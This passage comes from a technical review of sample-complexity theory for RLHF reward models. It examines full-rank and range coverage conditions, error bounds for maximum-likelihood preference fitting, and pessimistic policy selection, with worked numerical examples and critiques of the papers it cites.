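- L, the greatest length of any feature vector φ(x, a), which enters through γ
- γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), which reflects how little a label reveals when preferences are very strong
- λI, the identity matrix times a small number, which makes the norm on the left positive for every nonzero error

The bound concerns θ̂ as a whole, but developers need to know the error in the reward difference for a particular new pair. Write M for Σ_D + λI. This matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so it has an invertible square root, and

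(θ̂ − θ*)·z = (M^(1/2)(θ̂ − θ*)) · (M^(−1/2)z)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Therefore

|θ̂·z − θ*·z| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_M · ‖z‖_{M⁻¹}, where ‖z‖_{M⁻¹} = √(zᵀM⁻¹z)

The lemma bounds the first factor, which is the same for every new pair. The second factor is large when few comparisons cover the direction of z. Like Σ_D, it doesn't depend on the labels.

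If Σ_D is invertible, Zhu and colleagues allow λ = 0. Otherwise λ must be positive, but that adds no information about the null directions. For z in the null space, ‖z‖²_{M⁻¹} equals ‖z‖²/λ. Multiplying this by the term λB² in the lemma gives B²‖z‖², so the bound on the error never falls below C·B‖z‖, however large n is. The cap on the length of θ already limits the error to 2B‖z‖.

The same inequality shows why full rank limits the reward a greedy policy can lose. Let a* be the best response to a prompt x under θ*, and let â be the response the greedy policy chooses under θ̂. Since θ̂ ranks â at least as high as a*, the reward lost by choosing â is at most (θ* − θ̂)·z, with z = φ(x, a*) − φ(x, â). Nobody knows â before training, so a guarantee has to bound this loss for every z that might arise.

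The *smallest eigenvalue* of Σ_D, λ_min, provides such a guarantee. It is the smallest average of (v·zᵢ)² over all unit vectors v, and it is positive exactly when Σ_D has full rank. With λ = 0, the factor ‖z‖_{M⁻¹} is at most ‖z‖/√λ_min, which is at most 2L/√λ_min for every pair of responses. In their extension to multi-step problems, Zhu and colleagues accordingly note that the greedy policy performs well without pessimism if Σ_D is invertible and covers all directions well.

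### Full rank with poor coverage

Covering all directions well requires more than full rank, because a full-rank matrix can still cover some directions very thinly. Suppose 1% of the comparisons in the running example have z = (1, 0, 0) and the two original kinds make up 49.5% each. Then Σ_D has the rows (0.505, 0.495, 0), (0.495, 0.495, 0) and (0, 0, 0.495). It is invertible, but its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.005.

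The squared factor zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z is 2.02 for z = (1, 1, 0) and about 402 for z = (1, −1, 0), where one response is more accurate and shorter than the other. The data contain no pairs of the second kind, so the estimate has to combine two other kinds, using (1, −1, 0) = 2(1, 0, 0) − (1, 1, 0). Squaring each coefficient and dividing by that kind's share of comparisons gives 4/0.01 + 1/0.495, or about 402. Nearly all of this comes from the (1, 0, 0) pairs, which make up only 1% of the comparisons.

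The bound on the squared error is proportional to this factor and inversely proportional to n, so (1, −1, 0) needs about 200 times as many comparisons as (1, 1, 0) for the same accuracy.

The usual large-sample approximation for logistic regression turns these factors into standard errors. If θ* = (2, 0, 1), the results are:

| Feature difference z | True reward difference | Squared factor | Standard error with 10,000 comparisons | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
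|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 1,900 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 100 | 0.31 | 95,000 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 402 | 0.62 | 383,000 |

With 10,000 comparisons, the estimate is likely to be about three standard errors above zero, which leaves little doubt that annotators prefer the shorter, more accurate response. With 1,000 comparisons, only about ten of which have z = (1, 0, 0), the standard error is close to 2 and even the sign is in doubt. Σ_D is the same in both cases, so checking only its rank would not reveal the difference. A better check is to compute zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z for the kinds of pair that matter and divide by n.

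### What strong preferences cost

The constant γ comes from the slope of the logistic function. At a reward difference t, the slope is 1/(2 + e^(−t) + e^t). It is largest at t = 0, where it equals 1/4, and it shrinks exponentially as t grows. At LB = 5, γ is about 1/150.

Labels are uninformative where the logistic curve has a shallow slope. When the reward difference is 5, annotators choose the better response 99.3% of the time, and when it is 6, they do so 99.8% of the time. Telling these two cases apart takes many labels, because almost all labels will be the same in both.

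The number of comparisons needed under the lemma grows with 1/γ², which is about 22,600 at LB = 5, compared with 16 if the slope were always 1/4. Part of this increase is an artefact of the proof. In the large-sample approximation, the variance grows only with 1/slope, so if every pair had a reward difference of 5, the factor would be about 150, compared with 4 at a slope of 1/4. The lemma also applies the shallowest slope to all comparisons, while most real pairs may be much closer in reward. The exponential growth still occurs when all the pairs that cover some direction have large reward differences.

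The lemma's γ may be too favourable. If rewards range from −LB to LB, two of them can differ by as much as 2LB, and at LB = 5 the slope at that difference is about 1/22,000. Zhu and colleagues use 2LB when they split longer rankings into pairs. Using LB instead seems to require that reward differences also stay within LB.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) targets this exponential dependence on the largest reward, R_max, but in an online setting, where the learner gathers new preferences over several rounds and can influence which responses annotators compare. A developer with a fixed dataset can't do this. The exponential term remains in an offline analysis, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026), whose constant is the slope at twice the largest reward.

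### Exact recovery without label noise

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a setting without noisy labels, which helps show how much of the difficulty they cause. The developer has n training prompts and observes the true reward of every response. The policy π_θ has the KL-regularised form described earlier, with β = 1, and the developer looks for the θ that maximises the KL-regularised objective on the training prompts.

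For each prompt x, let V_x(θ) be the covariance matrix of the features of responses drawn from π_θ. Unlike Σ_D, this matrix is centred, but it equals half the average of z zᵀ over pairs of responses drawn independently from π_θ, so it measures the same kind of coverage. Li and colleagues assume that for every θ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of V_x(θ) over all prompts is at least some s > 0.

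Their proof relies on a simple formula. The gradient of the training objective is V_S(θ)(θ* − θ), where V_S(θ) is the average of V_x(θ) over the n training prompts. If V_S(θ) has no null space, the gradient is zero only at θ = θ*, so training that reaches a stationary point has found the true parameter exactly. It doesn't merely get closer as n grows. Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees that this happens with probability at least 1 − ρ if

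n > (128L⁴/s²)·( log(1/ρ) + d·log(432RL⁵/s²) )

where L again limits the length of the feature vectors and R is the radius of the region searched for θ.

Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulation in 20 dimensions. Each prompt corresponds to one of 20 perpendicular directions x, and its two responses have features x and −x. One direction appears with a small probability p, and the other 19 share the remaining probability equally. For each choice of p and the number of prompts n, the researchers ran 10,000 trials and counted how often all 20 directions appeared.

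The simulation tests only whether V_S has full rank, without fitting a reward or training a policy. Its results follow from elementary probability. The chance that the rare direction never appears in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, it takes 299 draws to see that direction with 95% probability, and with p = 0.001 it takes 2,995. The paper describes the failure rate as proportional to e^(−n) divided by the smallest eigenvalue. This understates the effect of rarity, because (1 − p)ⁿ is roughly e^(−pn), which has p in the exponent.

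The theorem requires a far larger sample. In this simulation, L = 1 and θ lies in the unit ball, so the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.004 when p = 0.01. With R = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of more than two billion prompts. The theorem establishes that exact recovery is possible, but its formula is not a useful guide to how much data a developer needs.

One observation of a direction is enough if rewards are exact, but human labels are noisy, so comparisons have to cover the direction many times and 299 draws are too few. In the running example, 299 comparisons would include about three with z = (1, 0, 0). If there are exactly three, the probability that their labels all agree is more than two-thirds, and when they do, the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite unless something else limits θ. It takes about 3,800 comparisons for the standard error on (1, −1, 0) to fall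 to 1, half the true reward difference.

### Whether real features can meet the condition

Full-rank assumptions remain common in theoretical work. Cho and Sun study how to protect the privacy of people whose conversations appear in preference data. They add noise while fitting a linear reward model, then derive policies from that model without consulting the data again, so they have good reason to want a reward that is accurate everywhere. They assume that the difference covariance for pairs drawn from the reference policy has a positive smallest eigenvalue, and they call such conditions standard. They cite Zhu and colleagues among the precedents, although the error bound in that paper holds without full rank.

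The assumption makes the loss function curve upwards in every direction, which gives it a single minimum and limits how far the added noise can move the estimate. Cho and Sun prove that the loss has this curvature with probability at least 1 − ρ once the number of comparisons, n, reaches (32L²/λ_min)·log(d/ρ). For the three features in the running example, this is about 26,000 comparisons if the 1% mixture describes the population, L = 1 and ρ = 0.05.

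Li and colleagues object that high-dimensional features rarely satisfy this condition. They argue that feature vectors typically lie on a low-dimensional surface because the prompts in a dataset have limited variety. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about the features of meaningful prompts and responses. If the features in the data occupy only a few hundred of several thousand dimensions, Σ_D has a large null space, and collecting more data of the same kind won't remove it. Li and colleagues therefore assume something weaker than full rank in the main part of their paper.

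The number of features also limits how well any dataset can cover every direction. The eigenvalues of Σ_D add up to the average squared length of the feature differences, which is at most 4L², so the smallest of the d eigenvalues is at most 4L²/d. With L = 1 and 4,000 features, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.001, a fifth of the value in the 1% mixture, even if the developer spreads the comparisons evenly across directions.

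The condition can also fail for harmless reasons, since every prompt-only feature adds a null direction to Σ_D. The developer has to remove all such features before the condition can hold. Yin and colleagues suggest a more general fix: work only within the range of the data's covariance matrix and use its smallest positive eigenvalue. They warn that the learned policy may then fall short of the best one by an amount that more data cannot reduce. Whether this loss is serious depends on whether real responses differ in the missing directions.

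### Problems with many steps

Full rank guarantees less when a policy makes a sequence of decisions and each one affects the next. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) compare this setting with one-step problems, where a linear reward and good feature coverage allow accurate predictions on any test distribution. The problem has one step when a language model writes a whole response and receives one reward for it.

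In a problem with H steps, the value of an action is the total reward that will follow if the policy continues from there. Wang and colleagues assume that this value is linear in d features for every policy, and that the data cover the features as evenly as possible at every step. With feature vectors of length at most 1, the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix can be at most 1/d, and they assume it equals 1/d. Even so, they construct problems in which any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. For 20 features and 10 steps, that is about ten billion samples. These problems have only two actions and a number of states proportional to d·H, so the difficulty does not come from a huge state space.

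The data include the reward at each step and the state that follows, but not the total future reward. A method has to estimate the value at the last step, use that estimate to work out the value one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial* that errors can grow from about √d at the last step to about d^(H/2) at the first. Wang and colleagues conclude that efficient estimation requires either data close to what the policy would produce or much stronger assumptions about the features.

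Comparisons of whole trajectories partly avoid this problem because annotators judge the total reward directly. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to these comparisons by summing the features over all steps. When the transition dynamics are known, they also obtain a guarantee for the resulting policy. But the largest possible reward difference grows with the number of steps H, so γ contains e^(2HLB), and the guarantee again weakens exponentially with H unless the rewards per step are small.

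## The case for covering only the space the features occupy

If responses only ever differ in a few hundred of several thousand feature dimensions, a developer may not need to learn anything about the rest. In the main part of their paper, Li and colleagues use this idea to replace the full-rank condition with a *range condition*, which requires the features of any new response to lie in, or very close to, the range of the data's covariance matrix.

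Li and colleagues argue that when the features don't span the whole space, θ* can't be identified exactly, so a theory that requires exact identification can't explain why RLHF works. They also argue that a developer wants a good policy, which doesn't require knowing θ* in full, because two parameter vectors produce the same policy if they differ only in a direction in which the features of responses to the same prompt never differ. They criticize earlier analyses for concentrating on how accurately the reward model is fitted and treating policy training as a step that always succeeds.

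However, their theorems, like their exact-recovery result, assume that the developer observes the true reward of every response to the training prompts, not preference labels. The paper concludes that RLHF can learn good general policies from "limited feedback", but the feedback is limited only in the number of prompts. The theorems best fit the second stage of RLHF, if we treat a finished reward model as the truth and ask whether a policy trained on some prompts does well on others. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), which cites the paper, considers rewards that may shift.

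### Training with known rewards

For each prompt x, let f_θ(x) be the average true reward of the KL-regularised policy π_θ minus its KL divergence from the reference policy. The penalty strength β is again 1, and other values only require dividing the reward by β. The developer wants to maximise J(θ), the average of f_θ(x) over all prompts, but can compute only J_S(θ), the average over a training set S of n prompts.

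As we saw, the gradient of J_S depends on V_S(θ), the average over the training prompts of the features' covariance matrix V_x(θ):

∇J_S(θ) = V_S(θ)(θ* − θ)

The derivation starts with a single prompt x. Differentiating f_θ(x) gives the average, over responses a from π_θ, of the gradient of log π_θ(a | x) times (θ* − θ)·φ(x, a). The gradient of log π_θ(a | x) is φ(x, a) minus its average under π_θ. The average of this centred vector times φ(x, a)ᵀ is V_x(θ), so averaging over prompts gives the formula.

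Training stops improving when the gradient is zero, which happens whenever θ* − θ lies in the null space of V_S(θ). Li and colleagues show that all such θ, of which there may be many, are global maxima of J_S and produce the same policy as θ* on every training prompt. Their policies can differ only on new prompts.

A vector v is in the null space of V_S exactly when v·φ(x, a) takes the same value for all responses to each training prompt, because only then is its variance zero. The range of V_S is therefore the span of the feature differences between responses to the same training prompt. It doesn't depend on θ, since every π_θ gives positive probability to the same responses. Li and colleagues prove this under the extra assumption that the feature vectors of all responses to a prompt are linearly independent. That assumption can't hold for a language model, which has far more possible responses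 than features, but the variance argument works without it.

### The range condition

Li and colleagues assume that for every prompt x, every response a and any training set S of n prompts,

φ(x, a) = V_S b + r, with ‖r‖ ≤ ε_n and ε_n = O(1/n)

where both b and the residual r may depend on x, a and S. The term V_S b is the part of the feature vector that lies in the range, and r is the part that lies in the null space. The condition allows V_S to have a null space of any size, as long as new feature vectors barely extend into it. As the number of prompts grows, the largest residual has to shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

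The central lemma turns this into a statement about policies. Suppose training has reached some θ where the gradient has length at most δ. The error θ* − θ is the sum of e_R, which lies in the range of V_S, and e_N, which lies in the null space. Only e_R affects the gradient, which equals V_S(θ)e_R. If σ₊ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of V_S, the gradient is at least σ₊ times as long as e_R, so ‖e_R‖ ≤ δ/σ₊. A small gradient therefore guarantees a small error inside the range but doesn't limit e_N.

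The vector b carries this guarantee over to responses that the developer has never seen. Its length is at most L/σ₊, where L is again the greatest length of a feature vector. The error in the reward of a new response is φ·(θ* − θ), and the covered part of φ contributes b·V_S(θ* − θ), which is at most Lσ₁δ/σ₊² if σ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of V_S. (The lemma evaluates these eigenvalues at several different θ. For simplicity, take σ₊ and σ₁ to be the worst values over all of them.)

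The residual contributes r·(θ* − θ). The search for θ stays within a ball of radius R, so two parameter vectors are never more than 2R apart, and the residual adds at most 2Rε_n. If θ₁ and θ₂ have gradients of length at most δ₁ and δ₂, then for every prompt and response

|φ·(θ₁ − θ₂)| ≤ 2Rε_n + Lσ₁(δ₁ + δ₂)/σ₊²

Finally, Li and colleagues convert differences in reward into differences in the objective. If X is twice the right-hand side, then |f_θ₁(x) − f_θ₂(x)| ≤ X + 2RL√X for every prompt x. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two probability distributions by the square root of their KL divergence. This square-root term determines the rate in all the theorems that follow.

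### Rates without the dimension

The theorems use *algorithmic stability*, the idea that a procedure generalises well if changing one training example hardly changes its result. Replacing one of the n prompts changes the gradient by at most 4RL²/n. A solution for the altered dataset therefore has a gradient of at most this length on the original one, and the lemma gives X = Γ/n, where

Γ = 4Rnε_n + 8RL³σ₁/σ₊²

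If ε_n is of order 1/n, the first term of Γ stays bounded as n grows. This is why the assumption includes that rate. Theorem 2 of the paper combines X with a standard result on stability to show that the performance of a solution θ_S on the training prompts differs from its performance on all prompts by an amount of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Theorem 3 adds the error from comparing a sample average with a true average. With probability at least 1 − ρ, J(θ*) − J(θ_S) is then at most a constant times

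(Γ/n + 2RL√(Γ/n))·log n·log(2/ρ) + RL√(log(4/ρ)/n)

Li and colleagues call the result dimension-free because the number of features, d, does not appear in it. They explain that directions outside the covered space contribute almost nothing to the error.

Real training stops before the gradient is exactly zero. For gradient ascent, which uses all n prompts at each of T steps, Theorems 4 and 5 give an error of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2). For stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one random prompt per step, Theorems 6 and 7 give an error of order T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2). To reduce the first term to the size of the second, gradient ascent needs n² steps (a million for 1,000 prompts) and the stochastic version needs n⁴ (a trillion). The guarantees apply to the step with the smallest full gradient, which the developer would have to find by computing the full gradient at every step.

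Longer training therefore improves stability, because more steps lead to a smaller gradient and, by the lemma, a smaller gradient implies greater stability. The standard stability results for non-convex problems, due to Hardt, Recht and Singer, instead get weaker as the number of steps grows.

The claim to be dimension-free is less convincing, because σ₊ depends on the dimension. As with Σ_D, covering more directions forces the smallest eigenvalue down. If the data cover m directions, σ₊ is at most L²/m. Since σ₁ is at least as large as σ₊, Γ is at least 8RLm. With R = L = 1 and 1,000 covered directions, the term 2RL√(Γ/n) alone falls below 0.1 only when n exceeds 3.2 million, even before the logarithmic factors.

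Eigenvalues can also shrink as the dataset grows. If only one of n prompts varies in some direction, σ₊ is at most L²/n. Γ contains 1/σ₊², so it may then grow like n², which makes the bound useless. Adding a prompt that reveals a new direction reduces the residual but can also weaken the guarantee. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) is more explicit about a similar constant that measures feature diversity, noting that its size depends on the geometry of the feature map.

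### A simpler and stronger bound

The weak rates and the eigenvalues are partly a product of the proof. Li and colleagues show elsewhere in the paper that the objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence from π_θ to the optimal policy π_θ*. So on each prompt

f_θ*(x) − f_θ(x) = KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_θ*(· | x))

This identity gives a better bound on the loss in a few lines, though they don't use it for that. Let Δ be the largest error in any reward difference on prompt x, that is, the maximum of |(θ* − θ)·z| over pairs of responses. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, the KL divergence is at most Δ²/8, and so is the loss on the prompt. For a general penalty strength β, the loss is at most Δ²/(8β).

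At a solution θ_S, the error θ* − θ_S lies in the null space, so the covered part of z contributes nothing to Δ. Each feature vector has a residual of at most ε_n, so z has a residual of at most 2ε_n, and Δ is at most 4Rε_n. The loss is then at most 2R²ε_n² on every prompt, a bound that doesn't depend on any eigenvalue. If ε_n is of order 1/n, the loss is of order 1/n², which shrinks much faster than 1/√n. Even a residual of order n^(−1/4) would be enough for the rate in Theorem 3.

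We can check the bound on the loss in the running example. Suppose the training prompts vary only in the directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the true vector is θ* = (2, 0, 1), and training ends at (1, 1, 1). A new prompt has two equally likely responses, one of which is one unit more accurate. The true reward difference is 2 and the learned one is 1, so Δ = 1 and the bound is 0.125. The optimal policy gives the better response 88% of the time and the learned policy gives it 73% of the time. The actual loss is 0.083, which is below the bound.

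Covering only the space the features occupy also improves the rates for gradient ascent. With step size η, each step multiplies the error θ* − θ by the matrix I − ηV_S(θ). The part of the error in the null space never changes, while the part in the range shrinks geometrically as long as σ₊ stays above some fixed positive value. Gradient ascent therefore doesn't need a trillion steps, although it still learns directions with tiny eigenvalues slowly.

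With exact rewards, then, the quality of the final policy depends only on the residual.

### How fast the residual shrinks

Li and colleagues assume that ε_n is of order 1/n without deriving it from any description of how the prompts arise. Read literally, the assumption is also very strong, because it applies to any training set. If a training set consists of n copies of one prompt, its range is the same for every n, so the residuals don't change with n either. Constant residuals can be bounded by a multiple of 1/n for all n only if they are zero, so this one prompt would have to cover the features of every other prompt.

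They clearly mean a weaker condition, since they describe the range as expanding as more diverse prompts are added. But the stability argument compares the worst possible pairs of training sets, so assuming the condition only for typical training sets would leave a gap in the proof. The simpler bound avoids this gap because it applies to whichever training set the developer has.

A rate of 1/n does hold on average, even without the assumption. Suppose that the prompts come independently from one distribution, and that the feature differences between responses to the same prompt span m dimensions in total. The chance that a new prompt has any feature difference outside the range of V_S is then at most

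m/(n + 1)

To see why, we can pool the new prompt with the n training prompts and call a prompt essential if it has a feature difference that the other n together don't cover. Picking one such difference from each essential prompt gives linearly independent vectors, so at most m prompts are essential. All n + 1 prompts are equally likely to be essential, so the new prompt is essential with probability at most m/(n + 1).

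The learned policy is optimal on a new prompt unless that prompt is essential, in which case the loss is at most 2R²L², because Δ can't exceed 4RL. The expected loss is therefore at most 2R²L²·m/(n + 1). InstructGPT's policy training used 31,000 prompts. If the feature differences between its responses occupied 400 dimensions, an average of at most 1.3% of new prompts would have feature differences that the training prompts didn't cover, even if there were thousands of features in total.

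This supports Li and colleagues' main intuition, since the dimension that matters is that of the space the features occupy. It doesn't support a dimension-free rate, because the rate still depends on that dimension, m.

The average loss can be small even when a reward model fails completely on rare prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 concerns a drug interaction, and responses differ in some safety feature only on these prompts. A sample of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none of them. The average loss is tiny, but the largest residual is as big as it was before any data were collected. *PoEM* (2026) predicts the outcome of reward training by combining existing policies. It usually measures coverage as an average over sampled responses, but it needs a uniform version to bound the distance between the predicted policy and the optimal one. Large errors on a few responses can barely change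 the average but strongly affect a policy that weights responses exponentially by reward.

### Simulations with too few prompts

Li and colleagues test their theorems in a simulated problem whose features occupy only part of the space, 24 of 32 dimensions in one version and 32 of 38 in another. Each prompt is a random unit vector with two responses. The features of each response are the prompt's projection onto one of the 24 or 32 perpendicular axes, chosen at random. The researchers vary n from 7 to 22 and estimate the loss on 15,000 test prompts. They run gradient ascent for 50n² steps and stochastic gradient ascent for 10n⁴, which is about 2.3 million steps at n = 22. They report that the loss scales as n^(−1/2), as the theorems predict.

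The range condition doesn't hold in these simulations, at least not uniformly. Each prompt has only two responses, so it adds at most one dimension to the range. Since n is at most 22, at least two dimensions remain uncovered when there are 24, and at least ten when there are 32.

Coverage of individual axes is worse. Seven prompts involve at most 14 axes, so at least ten of the 24 have not appeared at n = 7. If the two responses always use different axes, an average of about 3.5 of the 24 axes, or 7.7 of the 32, are still missing at n = 22. When a response lies on a missing axis, its residual is its whole feature vector, which can have a length close to 1. The largest residual is therefore about 1 at n = 7 and, in nearly every run, at n = 22.

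The paper argues that the simulation fits the assumption because residuals shrink "statistically" as n grows. This is true of the average residual, but the assumption and the theorems concern the largest one. The measured loss is also an average, so the simulation doesn't test whether a uniform 1/n rate is plausible or what follows from it.

n also varies too little to establish a power law. Between n = 7 and n = 22, n^(−1/2) falls by 44%, and many other declining curves would look similar. The curve can't continue in any case, because once the range includes all 24 or 32 dimensions, the exact solution gives the optimal policy on every prompt and its loss is zero.

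In another set of simulations, the features occupy 14 of 18 dimensions, and the researchers vary the number of training steps with n fixed at 7 or 10. The loss falls as training continues, which agrees with the prediction that more steps don't harm generalisation. The geometric shrinkage of the error within the range would also explain this fall.

### Features that cancel

The assumption is also too strict because it requires each response's feature vector to lie near the range of V_S, although V_S depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. We saw earlier that comparing a response at (1, 1) with one at (1, 0) determines their reward difference even though neither vector is in the range.

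The assumption fails if even one feature depends only on the prompt. If the prompt's difficulty is added as a fourth feature in the running example, the fourth row and column of V_S are zero. Every response to a prompt of difficulty 1 then has a residual of at least 1, however many training prompts there are. Yet *PoEM* notes that a reward term that depends only on the prompt shifts the KL-regularised objective by the same constant for every policy.

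The remedy is to impose the condition on feature differences:

φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′) = V_S b + r

for any two responses to the same prompt. The proof can accommodate this. Its formula for the KL divergence between two policies appears to have a sign error. With the sign corrected, the divergence is θ₁ − θ₂ times the difference between two average feature vectors for the same prompt, so anything the responses share cancels. The simpler bound uses only differences from the start.

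### From known rewards to preference labels

Li and colleagues don't extend the range condition to preference labels, but we can derive a version of it from results we already have. The derivation works with feature differences throughout, as does *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) when it measures uncertainty in preference data. Let z be the feature difference of a new pair, and split it as

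z = Σ_D b + r

with r in the null space of Σ_D. The error in the estimated reward difference then has two sources:

|θ̂·z − θ*·z| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ_D}·‖b‖_{Σ_D} + 2B‖r‖

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error from the covered part of z by the product on the right. By Zhu and colleagues' lemma, the first factor shrinks like 1/√n as the number of labels n grows. The labels depend only on the component of θ in the range of Σ_D, so we can apply the lemma within that range and replace d by the rank of Σ_D. The second factor, ‖b‖_{Σ_D}, is large when z relies on thinly covered directions, where Σ_D has small eigenvalues. The bound therefore depends on these eigenvalues when labels are noisy, although they didn't matter when rewards were exact.

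The term 2B‖r‖, where B is again the greatest length allowed for θ, bounds the error from the residual. More labels on the same pairs don't reduce this term. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* criticises bounds that contain non-zero constants independent of the sample size, and offers one without them. But for a pair outside the range, some such constant is unavoidable unless an assumption restricts θ, because even exact preference probabilities for the labelled pairs don't determine that pair's reward difference.

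In the running example, z = (1, 0, 0) represents a response that is one unit more accurate. Its covered part is (½, ½, 0), and its residual is (½, −½, 0), which has length 0.71. If we know only that θ has length at most √5, the term 2B‖r‖ is 3.2, which is more than the true reward difference of 2.

The data allow a tighter limit. They fix the component of θ in the range at (1, 1, 1), which has length √3. The null component can then have length at most √(5 − 3) = √2, so it changes the reward difference by at most √2·‖r‖, which is 1. For several new pairs, the limits with exact preference probabilities are:

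| Feature difference z | Covered part | Residual | Length of residual | Possible reward differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, −1) | (2, 2, −1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 0.9, 0) | (0.95, 0.95, 0) | (0.05, −0.05, 0) | 0.07 | 1.8 to 2 |
| (3, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | 2 to 6 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | (½, −½, 0) | 0.71 | 0 to 2 |
| (1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | −2 to 2 |

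The pair (1, 0.9, 0) is outside the range, but its residual is small enough not to matter much. An approximate range condition is useful for cases like this. The pairs (3, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) have the same residual, yet the data determine which response is better only for (3, 1, 0), because its covered part contributes a reward difference of 4. A residual therefore has to be small relative to what the covered part contributes.

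Preference data raises a more serious difficulty because it usually covers fewer responses. With known rewards, V_S includes every response that the reference policy could give to a training prompt, however improbable, whereas a preference dataset usually contains only two responses per prompt. The counting argument still applies to new pairs from the same source as the old ones, but the trained policy is a different source. With 100,000 independent comparisons whose differences span 4,000 dimensions, at most 4% of new pairs from the original source are expected to have differences outside that span.

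Suppose the reference policy writes in some unusual style once in a million responses. The 200,000 responses in the dataset will probably include no example of it, so the comparisons may provide no information about its value. If θ̂ by chance gives this style a reward 3 higher than the alternatives, a KL-regularised policy with β = 0.2 multiplies its odds by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. The trained policy will then use the style in roughly three responses out of four.

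## The case for covering one good policy and being pessimistic elsewhere

A learner that discounts its reward estimates for uncovered responses would avoid overusing the unusual style in the last example, without any new data. It could also work under a much weaker condition than full rank, called *single-policy coverage*, which requires the data to cover only the feature direction of one good policy.

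A policy that maximises the estimated reward favours responses that the estimate overrates, so one large overestimate on any available response can lead to a bad choice. A learner that uses *pessimism* instead scores each policy by its lowest value under any reward function consistent with the data. If the true reward function is among these, no policy's score exceeds its true value, so a bad policy can't score well. The learner can still underrate a good policy, but not by much if the data cover that policy well.

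### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues turn this principle into an algorithm for linear rewards. As before, M stands for Σ_D + λI. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit θ̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a *confidence set* of all parameter vectors θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_M ≤ f. The radius f is the right-hand side of the maximum-likelihood error bound, so the set contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ.
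3. For each policy, take the average feature vector of its responses and subtract a fixed *reference vector* v. Call the result u, and find the lowest value of θ·u over the confidence set.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

The third step has a closed form. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in well-covered directions and long in poorly covered ones, and the lowest value of θ·u over it is

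θ̂·u − f‖u‖_{M⁻¹}

The first term is the policy's estimated gain over the reference, and the second is a margin for uncertainty. (The formula ignores the limits that Zhu and colleagues place on θ. Those limits shrink the set, so the formula is at worst too cautious.)

In the running example, the data cover (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) equally. Let λ = 0.01, f = 0.3 and θ̂ = (2, 0, 1), and let v be the feature vector of a reference response. One alternative is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the reference, so its difference from v is u = (1, 1, 0). Another is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter, so u = (1, −1, 0). Both have an estimated gain of 2, so a greedy learner ranks them equally.

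M has eigenvalue 1.01 in the direction of (1, 1, 0) and 0.01 in the direction of (1, −1, 0). Both vectors have squared length 2, so the margins are 0.3·√(2/1.01) = 0.42 and 0.3·√(2/0.01) = 4.24, and the lower bounds are 1.58 and −2.24. The reference scores 0, so the learner accepts the first alternative and rejects the second in favour of the reference. The rejection is justified because the confidence set contains θ′ = (0, 2, 1), which fits the data just as well as θ̂ and gives the second alternative a gain of −2.

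| Difference from the reference | Estimated gain | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 6 | 4.33 | 1.67 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2.13 | −0.13 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 4.24 | −2.24 |

Pessimism can still choose a response with an uncovered component. For example, (3, 1, 0) has the widest margin in the table but also the highest lower bound.

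### What the guarantee requires

Theorem 3.2 of the paper bounds how much the resulting policy, π̂, can lose. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average true reward falls short of the optimal policy's by at most

2f‖u*‖_{M⁻¹}

where u* is the optimal policy's average feature vector minus v. The quantity ‖u*‖_{M⁻¹} is the *coverage factor*, and it involves the features of no policy except the optimal one.

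To prove this, suppose θ* is in the confidence set. Then the true value of π̂ is at least its lowest value over the set, which is at least the optimal policy's lowest value, because π̂ maximizes the lowest value. The optimal policy's lowest value is at most 2f‖u*‖_{M⁻¹} below its true value, because θ* and every other θ in the set are within f of θ̂.

This argument doesn't require the policy we compare π̂ with to be optimal. Zhu and colleagues note that the same bound holds for any other policy, with that policy's own coverage factor. So if the data cover the best policy poorly but a slightly worse one well, π̂ will do nearly as well as the slightly worse one. A similar bound holds when developers split longer rankings into pairs.

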